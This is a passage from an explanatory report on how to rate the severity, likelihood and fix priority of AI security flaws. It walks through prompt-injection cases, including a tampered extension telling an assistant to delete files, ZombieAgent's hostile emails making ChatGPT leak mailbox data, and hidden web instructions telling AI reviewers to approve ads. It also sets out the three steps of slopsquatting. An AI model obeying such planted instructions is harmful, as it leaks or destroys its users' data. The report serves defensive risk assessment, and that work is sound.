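Before the attack, Critical would have been a reasonable rating for anyone whose assistant could delete files or cloud resources without asking. Amazon scored it 5.1, or Medium, afterward. The vector in NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025) records a Low loss of integrity and no other loss, and the NVD has not added its own score. The two ratings are compatible because Amazon scored a finding, the broken code in version 1.84.0, and 5.1 is fair for that. A team rating the threat class should ask what the same attack would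 have done without the typing mistake.

The case should have raised estimates of how easily an attacker can get hostile instructions into a trusted product. The altered extension went through Amazon's release process, and Amazon publicly acknowledged the problem almost a week after the code became available. By comparison, PyPI received its first report about LiteLLM after 79 minutes. Working malware may be easier to notice because it has observable effects.

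The case doesn't show how often the final step would have worked. Even if the code had run, the assistant might have refused to wipe anything, or the user's permissions might have prevented it from doing so. A near miss like this provides good evidence about the steps the attacker completed, but none about the rest. It also complicates incident counts, because a database of attacks would include it but a database of harms would not.

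### ZombieAgent: a serious flaw with no known victim

The security company Radware (2026) gave the name ZombieAgent to a prompt injection flaw in ChatGPT. A hostile email could make ChatGPT leak private information from a connected mailbox when the user asked it to do an ordinary task with their mail. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reports that Radware told OpenAI about the flaw in September 2025 and that OpenAI released a fix on December 16.

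This is similar to the attack on the version of the mail assistant that can send mail, so it would also be Critical under Microsoft's table. EchoLeak had already shown that this kind of flaw could exist in a major product. A Critical rating would therefore have been reasonable before ZombieAgent, at least for users who had connected a mailbox containing something worth stealing.

The ZombieAgent disclosure affected estimates of both likelihood and severity. Radware had found an earlier ChatGPT flaw, ShadowLeak, and OpenAI had responded by restricting how the assistant could open web addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that ZombieAgent got around that restriction completely. A firm that had lowered its estimate of likelihood after the first fix would have had to raise it again. Radware also demonstrated versions of the attack that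 stayed in the assistant's long-term memory or spread to other people's mailboxes. These versions are more severe because a thief could reach more people or keep reading a user's conversations for months, rather than copying a few emails once.

Radware names no victims of attacks using the flaw, and neither does the coverage in SecurityWeek, Infosecurity Magazine or TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. A Radware vice president said in the company's press release that attackers were already exploiting the "blind spot" around AI agents. But the release's legal notice lists that sentence as an example of a forward-looking statement, which actual events might not match.

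Even so, OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, states that data thefts had already occurred and classes the harm as realised. An AI system wrote the entry and seems to have mistaken the researchers' demonstrations for crimes. Anyone counting incidents from such a database would record an attack with victims when the evidence supports only a disclosed flaw. The same mistake could affect larger collections, such as the 7,714 records behind OWASP's ranking, if their classifiers also work from news reports.

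The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring. The theft would have happened on OpenAI's servers, where a customer's security tools could not have detected it, and the flaw remained open for about three months after Radware reported it. Presumably only OpenAI has logs that could show whether anyone's data was stolen.

### Injections on the public web

Some attackers leave injections on public web pages, so researchers can look for attempted attacks without waiting for a victim. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) examined 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one affected page per 100,000 URLs. A few recurring templates accounted for most of the injections.

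At that rate, an assistant that read 200 random pages a day would come across an affected page about 0.7 times a year, and a company with 1,000 such assistants could expect about 700 encounters a year. Real users don't visit pages at random, so the true figure could be far higher or lower, and an encounter doesn't necessarily lead to a successful attack. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page's code that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. An assistant that receives only the visible text would never process those.

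Most injections on the web also seem to be fairly harmless. In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They mostly found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and some tried to make an assistant delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion example it published was unlikely to succeed, and found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

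The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the archive's size, which varies from month to month. The rise is a reason to keep measuring, but a firm can't calculate a probability from it.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming account. Its *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March, says that attackers are actively using web-based injection and lists 22 techniques the team has seen. One page, advertising military glasses at a fake discount, contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 calls this the first reported attempt of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in real use.

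The difference in tone comes partly from how Unit 42 rates severity. It can seldom see whether an injection succeeded, so it grades the attacker's intent:

- **Low:** making the assistant produce nonsense, or keeping it from copying a page
- **Medium:** biasing a decision, such as getting a job applicant approved
- **High:** fraud, phishing or unauthorised payments
- **Critical:** destroying data or compromising a whole system

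This scale rates a hidden command to delete all the user's files as Critical, even if the command is so crude that no current assistant would obey it. The mail assistant that can only write summaries couldn't obey it at all. An intent rating helps track what attackers are after, but it is a poor guide to the risk for a particular product until somebody checks what that product can do.

All these searches probably miss the most dangerous attempts. Google's search began with familiar phrases, and so did at least part of one by the security company Forcepoint, which Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes. A careful attacker would avoid such phrases. Someone who wanted a particular firm's contracts would also be more likely to send an email than to put up a web page and hope the firm's assistant reads it. The searches therefore support the modest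 claim that attempts on the open web are real, mostly unsophisticated and seldom aimed at serious harm. They are not a good basis for rating attacks on a mail assistant as unlikely.

### What Microsoft's testers learned

A red team attacks its own organisation's products to find flaws before outsiders do. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that Microsoft's AI red team carried out 80 operations on 100 products between 2021 and early 2025. Applications and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%. Microsoft drew eight lessons from this work and published five case studies, which cover conventional security flaws as well as psychological and social harms.

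Microsoft's report on 100 products offers lessons and case studies, which help in deciding what to test, but it doesn't give base rates. Base rates drawn from that many products could have been valuable. If Microsoft reported how many of its copilots had a flaw that leaked another user's data, for instance, a firm building a similar product would have a starting point for estimating its own risk.

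The team has also published a taxonomy of the ways AI agents fail, which Microsoft (2026) revised in June after 12 months of testing agents. The first version consisted largely of predictions. Testing confirmed some, disproved others, and revealed failures that nobody had predicted. The new version adds seven types of failure. One is the compromise of an agent's supply chain, which includes the registries, tool servers and prompt templates that agents load from outside.

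Some predictions failed, which is useful to know when reading untested frameworks such as ATFAA. The threats that real attacks and disclosed flaws added to the list matter more, because a team can't rate a threat it has left off, however good its scoring formula is.

The first version also lacked a category for agents that operate a computer through its screen, which have moved from research into commercial products. Microsoft has now added one, and says these agents expose language models to tricks that attackers previously used on people. This fits Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which was far easier to attack through a graphical interface than in a restricted coding test. The two companies worked separately and used different methods, so together their findings make a fairly good case for rating injection as more likely for such agents than for a tightly restricted coding tool.

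Red-team findings can't show how often criminals will attack. The testers work for Microsoft, so they can get information and time that an outsider might not have. The company can also fix what they find, so customers may never have faced the flaws they report.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers lose money if they badly misjudge either severity or likelihood, so they have a reason to estimate both. Their claims records would be excellent evidence for ratings, but very few records of AI-related claims are public.

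In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items. Fourteen of the items are policies or additions to policies written to cover AI losses, six are older kinds of insurance, and six exclude AI losses or are expected to. For each pair of threat and item, three people judged whether the insurer covers the threat, excludes it, is unclear about it or has no public position. They relied on public material such as product pages and regulatory filings, and counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it. The results therefore describe what insurers say they cover, which may be more than they would pay for.

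Some insurers sell cover for particular AI failures, such as hallucination or deepfake fraud, while others exclude anything arising from generative AI. Some older policies don't mention AI at all. A cyber policy might cover unauthorised access to a computer system, for example, but it is unclear whether that includes a prompt injection, because the attacker never logs in and the model may already have permission to read the data, such as a user's mailbox.

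Most of the specialised products are too new to have produced much evidence. Armilla launched its cover through Lloyd's of London in April 2025, and AIUC emerged publicly that July. The main exception is Munich Re, which has insured models since 2018 against drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from the training data. This cover may have come first because an insurer can test a model's accuracy before selling the policy and measure it again later, whereas an attacker's intentions are much harder to measure.

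Insurers can exclude a risk for reasons other than its severity, such as the chance that many customers will suffer the same loss at once. Leung and colleagues regard this as the one truly new problem for insurers, because thousands of firms may depend on the same underlying model. LiteLLM shows how shared software could also cause such losses. An insurer could afford to pay for a breach at Mercor, but might not survive paying for thousands of breaches at once. An exclusion for all generative AI also can't help anyone rank incidents by severity, because it covers trivial errors and disastrous leaks alike.

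Leung and colleagues argue that agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out need better controls before they need insurance. If the mail assistant can send messages, an insurer might reasonably require its owner to approve them first, just as it might require sprinklers in a warehouse.

Insurance premiums could eventually supply some of the missing numbers. If an insurer charged $10,000 a year for a policy that paid $1 million after a leak, it would presumably believe that the annual chance of a leak was below 1%, since the premium also has to cover its costs and profit. At present, such a price would reflect the insurer's caution as much as the risk. Premiums would be more informative if insurers published how many claims they received, what caused them and how much they paid.

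## How severe is confabulation as a security problem?

A false output does no harm until a person or a program relies on it, so its severity depends mostly on what they do with it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP counts false output as a risk when it seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Attackers can also exploit a false output if they can predict it.

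### How a false output leads to harm

Suppose a system administrator asks a chatbot whether a setting leaves a database open to the internet. The chatbot wrongly answers no, the administrator leaves the setting alone, and anyone who finds the database can read it. That is a security failure, even though no attacker influenced the answer.

People often check such answers, but not always in a way that would reveal the error. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test by Swiss and German researchers. On research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors, such as citing a source that doesn't exist, from 38.6% to 7%. The rate of claims that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. A reader who checks only that the source exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

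When software uses a model's output directly, there may be no person reading it. If the model writes code that calls an invented function, the program usually crashes the first time it reaches that line, and a programmer fixes it. More plausible errors are often more harmful because they don't cause a crash. A program with a wrong tax rate, for example, can go on producing wrong invoices for months.

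Agents can also pass errors to one another. One agent might record the wrong end date for a contract in a shared database, and a billing agent and a scheduling agent might then use that date without seeing the contract. Anyone who later compares the invoice with the calendar will find that they agree, because both came from the same mistake.

### Package names that don't exist

Attackers can exploit a particular error that models make when writing code. Programmers download packages from public registries such as PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm. Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation just fails. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, so an attacker can do the following:

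1. Ask a model many programming questions and note the package names it invents.
2. Upload malware to the registry under one of those names.
3. Wait for the model to recommend the name to a programmer, who installs the malware.

Slopsquatting does not require the attacker to contact the victim or tamper with the model. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

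The main study of invented package names is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024). They had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples and found 205,474 different invented names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

An attacker needs invented names that recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never reappeared. Many of these errors are therefore stable, and an attacker can find them by repeating the question. The average error rate doesn't distinguish them from random slips, which are of little use to an attacker.

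### Newer models still invent packages

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026.

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
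| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last on one measure and first on the other, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. These figures come from a November revision and are about a fifth lower than Churilov's earlier ones, which included some correct code as errors.

The rates Churilov found are close to those of 2024's commercial models, but the comparison is loose because Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model which packages its code needed, whereas Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements. Stronger models have come out since April, and Churilov did not test agents that can look up a package before recommending it.

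All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package published under one of them could reach users of several companies' products. The overlap also makes a second model less useful for checking the first one's work, since both may make the same mistake.

Attackers don't yet seem to be exploiting invented package names on a large scale. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov tracked, somebody registered 25 within about six months. One of those packages is known to have contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect 22 of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

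These figures allow a rough estimate. If about 3% of answers contain an invented name, and somebody registers about 1.1% of those names within six months, then

0.03 × 0.011 = 0.00033

or about one answer in 3,000 would point to a newly registered package. Most of those packages may be harmless. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that registered names come up as often as the rest, and a competent attacker would pick the common ones.

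Automatically checking that a package exists would stop an installation only if nobody had registered the name yet. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer, and half of the suspicious package names they flagged were already on PyPI. These were low-quality packages named similarly to well-known projects. A classifier flagged them, so some may be harmless, but an existence check would have let them all through.

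Slopsquatting is about as severe as the LiteLLM attack for a firm whose agents automatically install packages on machines that hold cloud credentials. How often the model generates nonexistent package names affects only the likelihood of an attack. A list of approved packages would reduce the exposure without making the model more accurate.

### False reports sent to maintainers

Confabulation also causes trouble for people who fix security flaws. The best published numbers come from curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has documented a large number of AI-written vulnerability reports, which increased sharply during 2025. His slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examine one report in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up.

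The curl project tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site that covers free software. A form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting to it. The project also banned reporters, but they could open new accounts. Stenberg also said that every report came labelled critical, presumably because reporters hoped for a large reward. This made the label useless for sorting reports. The project stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026. Stenberg, quoted in ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, said this was to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched ones.

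The quality of reports to curl then improved quickly. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that 15 to 16% of reports in April were confirmed vulnerabilities, at or slightly above the 2024 level, while reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described a similar trend in an informal poll. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) describes invented reports as "practically gone" by October, although every recent report had involved AI to some extent. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, but curl had also removed its reward, and its figures can't separate the two causes.

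The remaining errors are mostly about severity. In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, rating one Medium and 44 Low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all Low | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Some of the gap arose because the maintainers had recently raised their standard for a Low rating. Stenberg adds that human reporters also struggle to tell bugs from vulnerabilities.

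The completely wrong finding was potentially the most harmful. It had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. A maintainer noticed the error, but a tool that applied patches automatically might have made curl less secure with no attacker involved.

A single false report usually does little more than waste somebody's time, but the wasted time adds up. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a vendor of security tools, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, and it would delay the review of real flaws in the same queue.

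### What a confabulation rate measures

AI models differ widely in how often they give false answers, and the tests define the rate in different ways. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent benchmark of factual recall, divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it did not get right, including those it declined to answer. HalluHard instead tests for false claims in three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The Omniscience figures for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* and *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

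| Model | Test | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Omniscience v1.1 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Omniscience v1.1 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Omniscience, July 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Omniscience, November 2025 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | HalluHard | About 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without web search | HalluHard | About 60% |

Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right and gave false answers to 88% of the rest, so its 88% rate amounts to false answers on about 41% of all questions. Opus 5's rate was 14 points higher than its predecessor's because it answered more often when uncertain, but its overall benchmark score improved.

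A model with a lower rate can be wrong more often. Suppose one model gets 90% of questions right and guesses wrongly on half of the rest. Its rate is 50%, and it gives false answers to 5% of the questions. Another model gets 40% right and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest. Its rate is 10%, but it gives false answers to 6% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong. Fable 5.1 would be more useful to somebody who checks every answer, but without that checking Carbon would be safer.

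None of these figures is a severity rating, because the tests don't measure how much harm a false answer would do. A wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose of a drug could each count as one error. A legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey comes somewhat closer. It gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. This separates errors that matter from those that don't, but it doesn't distinguish a material error that costs a client $500 from one that loses them their house.

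The rates are also a poor guide to likelihood in a particular product. A mail assistant, for example, summarises text it is given, which is a different task from recalling facts. And the harm depends on how many errors users catch. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and its users catch nine errors in ten, 2% of its answers are uncaught errors. If a better model is wrong 5% of the time but its users trust it more and catch only half the errors, the figure is 2.5%.

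### Does confabulation belong in security ratings?

Many security teams would leave confabulation to the people responsible for product quality or AI safety. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. It defines AI safety as, among other things, helping systems behave reliably and ethically. On those definitions, an unprompted mistake about a date is a safety problem.

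Counting confabulation as a security vulnerability would also be impractical, because every product built on a language model would have the same permanent finding, and the label would no longer help anyone choose between products or repairs. Similarly, if curl's maintainers had accepted all 45 labels from the scan, they would have issued 45 security notices, 40 of them about problems they did not consider vulnerabilities. Users who receive many such notices may start ignoring them.

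The argument for rating confabulation as a security problem is that severity measures consequences, and a victim loses as much whether or not anyone intended the harm. Vendors' severity tables exclude most content problems, so a false output may otherwise go unrated.

Invented package names provide a stronger argument for rating confabulation before anyone exploits it. The model's output is the same before and after an attacker registers the name. A team that rates only attacks would treat that output as a quality problem until the name was registered and as a possible Critical flaw afterward, when the easiest time to act had passed.

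Chang and colleagues define security and safety separately but put them in one framework because attackers combine the two, for example by using a prompt injection to get past content filters while stealing training data. This is a good reason to include false content that an attacker causes, but not errors the model makes by itself, such as a wrong date.

The objection about dilution is persuasive against rating confabulation as a class, because "the model is sometimes wrong" describes every product and gives an engineer nothing specific to fix. It is much weaker against a finding such as "the agent changes filing deadlines without confirmation", which a tester can reproduce and an engineer can fix. A sensible division would give the security team any false output that can run code, change data or trigger an action before a person can check it. Other false outputs could go to a quality team,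 but that team should still rate their severity, because a mistake that kills a patient is equally severe whichever team handles it.

### One false deadline in four settings

Suppose a model outputs the claim that a client has 60 days to appeal a judgment, when the real limit is 30. The ratings below are one reasonable set.

| Setting | What happens | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answer that a person checks | The user looks up the court's rules and finds the right limit | Low |
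| Generated code | A law firm's deadline calculator allows 60 days in every case | High |
| Agent with write access | The agent moves 200 correct deadlines in the firm's calendar to the later date | High, or Medium if the firm can easily restore them |
| Legal decision | A lawyer relies on the answer and files on day 45, and the court refuses the appeal | High, or Critical if the client stays in prison |

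The same model could make this mistake equally often in all four settings, so its confabulation rate can't explain the differences.

The chat answer is rated Low only because somebody checks it before acting on it. If the product enforces the check, the worst result is a few wasted minutes. If the product only advises users to verify important information, some won't, and the worst result is the same as in the legal decision, though the advice makes it less likely.

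The severity also depends on when the firm discovers the error. If it does so on day 25, it has to prepare the appeal in a hurry, but if it does so on day 31, the client may have lost the right to appeal. A log of the agent's changes could therefore lower the severity, but only if somebody reads it in time and the old dates are still available.

The code and the agent can affect many clients at once, while the lawyer's decision affects one. The lawyer's mistake can still be serious, because losing an appeal can be irreversible. Similarly, if the false statement were about the maximum dose of a drug, a single doctor who relied on it could kill a patient. That would justify a Critical rating even without an attacker or software acting on its own.

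In most cases, an attacker would gain little from the false deadline. If the model instead invented a package name, code generation could become the most dangerous of the four settings. Anyone who registered that name could run programs on the law firm's computers and read every client's files.

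## How should severity ratings decide what gets fixed first?

Few organisations fix every flaw they know about, so security teams have to choose what to fix first. Tenable cites a Verizon report which found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. Sorting by severity works poorly because attackers never use most high-scoring flaws.

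### High scores and actual attacks

The best evidence comes from ordinary software. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. In *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, Jacobs (2025) compared EPSS with a common rule of fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more, using about 239,000 CVEs and the attacks recorded over the following 30 days.

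| Rule | Share of all flaws the team must fix | Share of those flaws that attackers used | Share of all attacked flaws covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or more | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| Highest EPSS scores | 6% | 47% | About the same |

Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more means fixing 50.7% of all flaws, and it covers 74.6% of the attacked ones. Fixing a random 50.7% would cover about the same share of attacked flaws, 50.7%, so a flaw that scores 7 or more is only about 1.5 times as likely to be attacked as the average flaw. A flaw that EPSS selects is about 12 times as likely. An earlier paper, *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019), found that attackers used only 5 to 7% of the flaws that the CVSS rule selects.

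Jacobs helped build EPSS and has a company that sells support for it, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A bigger limitation is that the figures count attacks but don't measure the harm they did. The comparison shows that severity predicts attacks poorly, though CVSS was never designed to predict them. A team still needs severity to decide which of two equally likely attacks to prevent first.

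### How well do KEV and EPSS cover AI?

The government list is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which CISA has kept since 2021. It records flaws that attackers have already used, whereas EPSS predicts which ones they will use. In an example from GitHub (2024), a flaw with an EPSS score of about 90% at the 95th percentile has about a 90% chance of being exploited within 30 days, which is higher than the chance for 95% of other flaws. The probability and the percentile are easy to confuse. Jacobs's figures imply that attackers used only about 4% of all flaws in a month, so a flaw can rank above 90% of the others and still be unlikely to be attacked.

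Both sources cover the conventional software that AI products run on. In August, CISA listed a code injection flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, with a CVSS score of 9.8 (Paganini, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*, 2026). A September batch included a LiteLLM flaw (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026). CISA had already listed another LiteLLM flaw, scored 8.7 (Vulners, *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE*).

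EPSS scores only flaws that have a CVE. Version 5, released in June, scores every published CVE, more than 318,000 in total, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. It gives no score to an injection that a firm finds in its own mail assistant, a jailbreak, invented dates, or the flaws in hosted coding tools that vendors fixed without requesting a CVE. If a firm's software treats a missing EPSS score as zero, all of these will go to the bottom of the queue.

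Even when an AI flaw has a CVE, its EPSS score may not help much. EPSS is trained on recorded attacks, including detections on users' machines. An injection that steals mail through a hosted assistant probably leaves no trace on those machines, so a low EPSS score for a flaw like EchoLeak would be weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

### Decision trees that output an action

SSVC, the decision tree mentioned earlier, combines severity with other information without calculating a score. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, proposed it to avoid some of the problems with CVSS. An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions, called decision points, and looks up the combination of answers in a table. The original outcomes are:

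- **Defer:** do nothing for now.
- **Scheduled:** fix it during regular maintenance.
- **Out-of-Cycle:** fix it sooner than that, at the next opportunity.
- **Immediate:** drop other work and fix it.

CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes the agency's own version of the method. Its decision points are whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, how much the organisation's essential work depends on the product, and how much harm the public could suffer. The outcomes, from least to most urgent, are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. *Acuity Ramp*, a guide to adopting SSVC, lets a small team start with only whether a flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue and add questions such as system exposure as the team grows.

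US federal agencies must now work in much the same way. In June, CISA (2026) ordered them to set deadlines by four facts: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. Only the last of these concerns severity. Deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, and some flaws can wait until the next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

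CISA publishes three of the four answers for every CVE, according to its 2026 order, *BOD 26-04*. Agencies have to work out the fourth, exposure, themselves. In *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders*, Tenable calculates that taking a system off the public internet can extend the deadline for 76.7% of its flaws.

### A draft tree for AI agents

CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is a draft that adapts SSVC to agents, using factors similar to those in OWASP's scoring system of the same name. It has three decision points. The first is the state of exploitation. The second is the agentic impact level, which sorts agents into copilots (tight limits and human oversight), specialists (significant autonomy in one domain) and prime movers (broad autonomy and the ability to direct other systems). The third is how much damage a compromise could do, which is rated as contained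 (such as one user's data), significant (a major business function) or critical (the survival of the organisation or public safety).

| Exploitation | Agent | Contained | Significant | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Copilot | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
| None known | Specialist | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
| None known | Prime mover | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
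| Public proof of concept | Copilot | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
| Public proof of concept | Specialist | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle |
| Public proof of concept | Prime mover | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
| Active attacks | Copilot | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
| Active attacks | Specialist | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate | Immediate |
| Active attacks | Prime mover | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

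In CERT/CC's scheme, going from a proof of concept to active attacks makes the outcome more urgent in eight of the nine combinations, and the ninth is already Immediate. Going from no known exploit to a proof of concept changes the outcome in only three. OWASP's formula, by contrast, raises the score a lot for a proof of concept and barely raises it further for active attacks. CERT/CC's approach is better for deciding what to fix first, since a team choosing tonight's work mainly needs to know whether somebody is attacking.

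The draft counts a "well-known method of exploitation" as a proof of concept even if nobody has published one for the specific product. Prompt injection presumably always qualifies, so the first three rows are little use for it.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends setting the agent's level once for the whole system and reviewing it after major changes. This saves work and avoids arguments over each flaw, but two flaws in the same agent then share a level, so the team can rank them only by exploitation and damage.

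Allen Householder, one of SSVC's creators, opened version 0.1 of the draft in November 2025 and labelled it work in progress (ahouseholder, 2025). He plans to cut the factors behind the agent's level from twelve to ten, dropping opacity among others (ahouseholder, *Changes to Agentic Impact Level component decision tables*). A team could borrow the table's structure now, but its individual cells may still change.

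The online tool *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* puts flaws linked to a confirmed risk factor first, then those with an inconclusive assessment, then those nobody has assessed. It uses CVSS severity only to rank flaws within each group, so a Medium flaw in an agent that has been assessed comes before a Critical flaw in one that hasn't. A manager could also keep a flaw low on the list by delaying the assessment.

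### Two exposure tests for agents

Before rating an injection, a team can check whether the agent gives an attacker a route to serious harm. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists the three capabilities behind a data leak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and outside communication. Removing any one of them blocks the route. Of the three mail assistants, only the one that can send mail has all three capabilities, provided that the others' summaries can't display links or images.

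The trifecta covers only theft. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files may be unable to send anything out, and yet an attacker could use it to wipe a server. Meta's test, published in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), widens the third capability to include changing state, which means altering anything outside the conversation, such as a file or a bank balance. An agent may have at most two of the following in one session:

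- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant much like the sending version. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or have a person approve each draft before it goes to an unfamiliar recipient.

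Willison (2025) welcomed the wider rule in *New prompt injection papers*, then pointed out a gap in it on Hacker News (simonw, 2025). Meta's diagram marks the combination of A (untrusted input) and C (the power to change things) as safe, although the two together can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that posts on a company's public account could publish an attacker's text.

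Meta acknowledges that the rule also doesn't address agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and doesn't stop an injection from putting misinformation in an answer. An agent that handles only a firm's own documents can have access to sensitive data (B) and the ability to change it (C), satisfy the rule, and still overwrite the firm's records with invented figures.

Both tests also depend on somebody noticing every way data can leave the system. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox. Those emails could contain images hosted elsewhere, so opening one sent data to an attacker's server. A developer filling in a checklist could easily have answered "no" when asked whether the system communicates with the outside.

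### What research, incidents and system knowledge can each settle

A demonstrated attack shows that the worst case in the tested system is at least that bad, and a better attacker may do more harm. What the system allows sets the upper limit. Incidents and logs help a team estimate how often harm within that range occurs. A team that knows its system can also rule out many threats. Tenable cites an analysis by XM Cyber and the Cyentia Institute of more than 60 million security exposures, which found that 75% did not lead to a critical asset.

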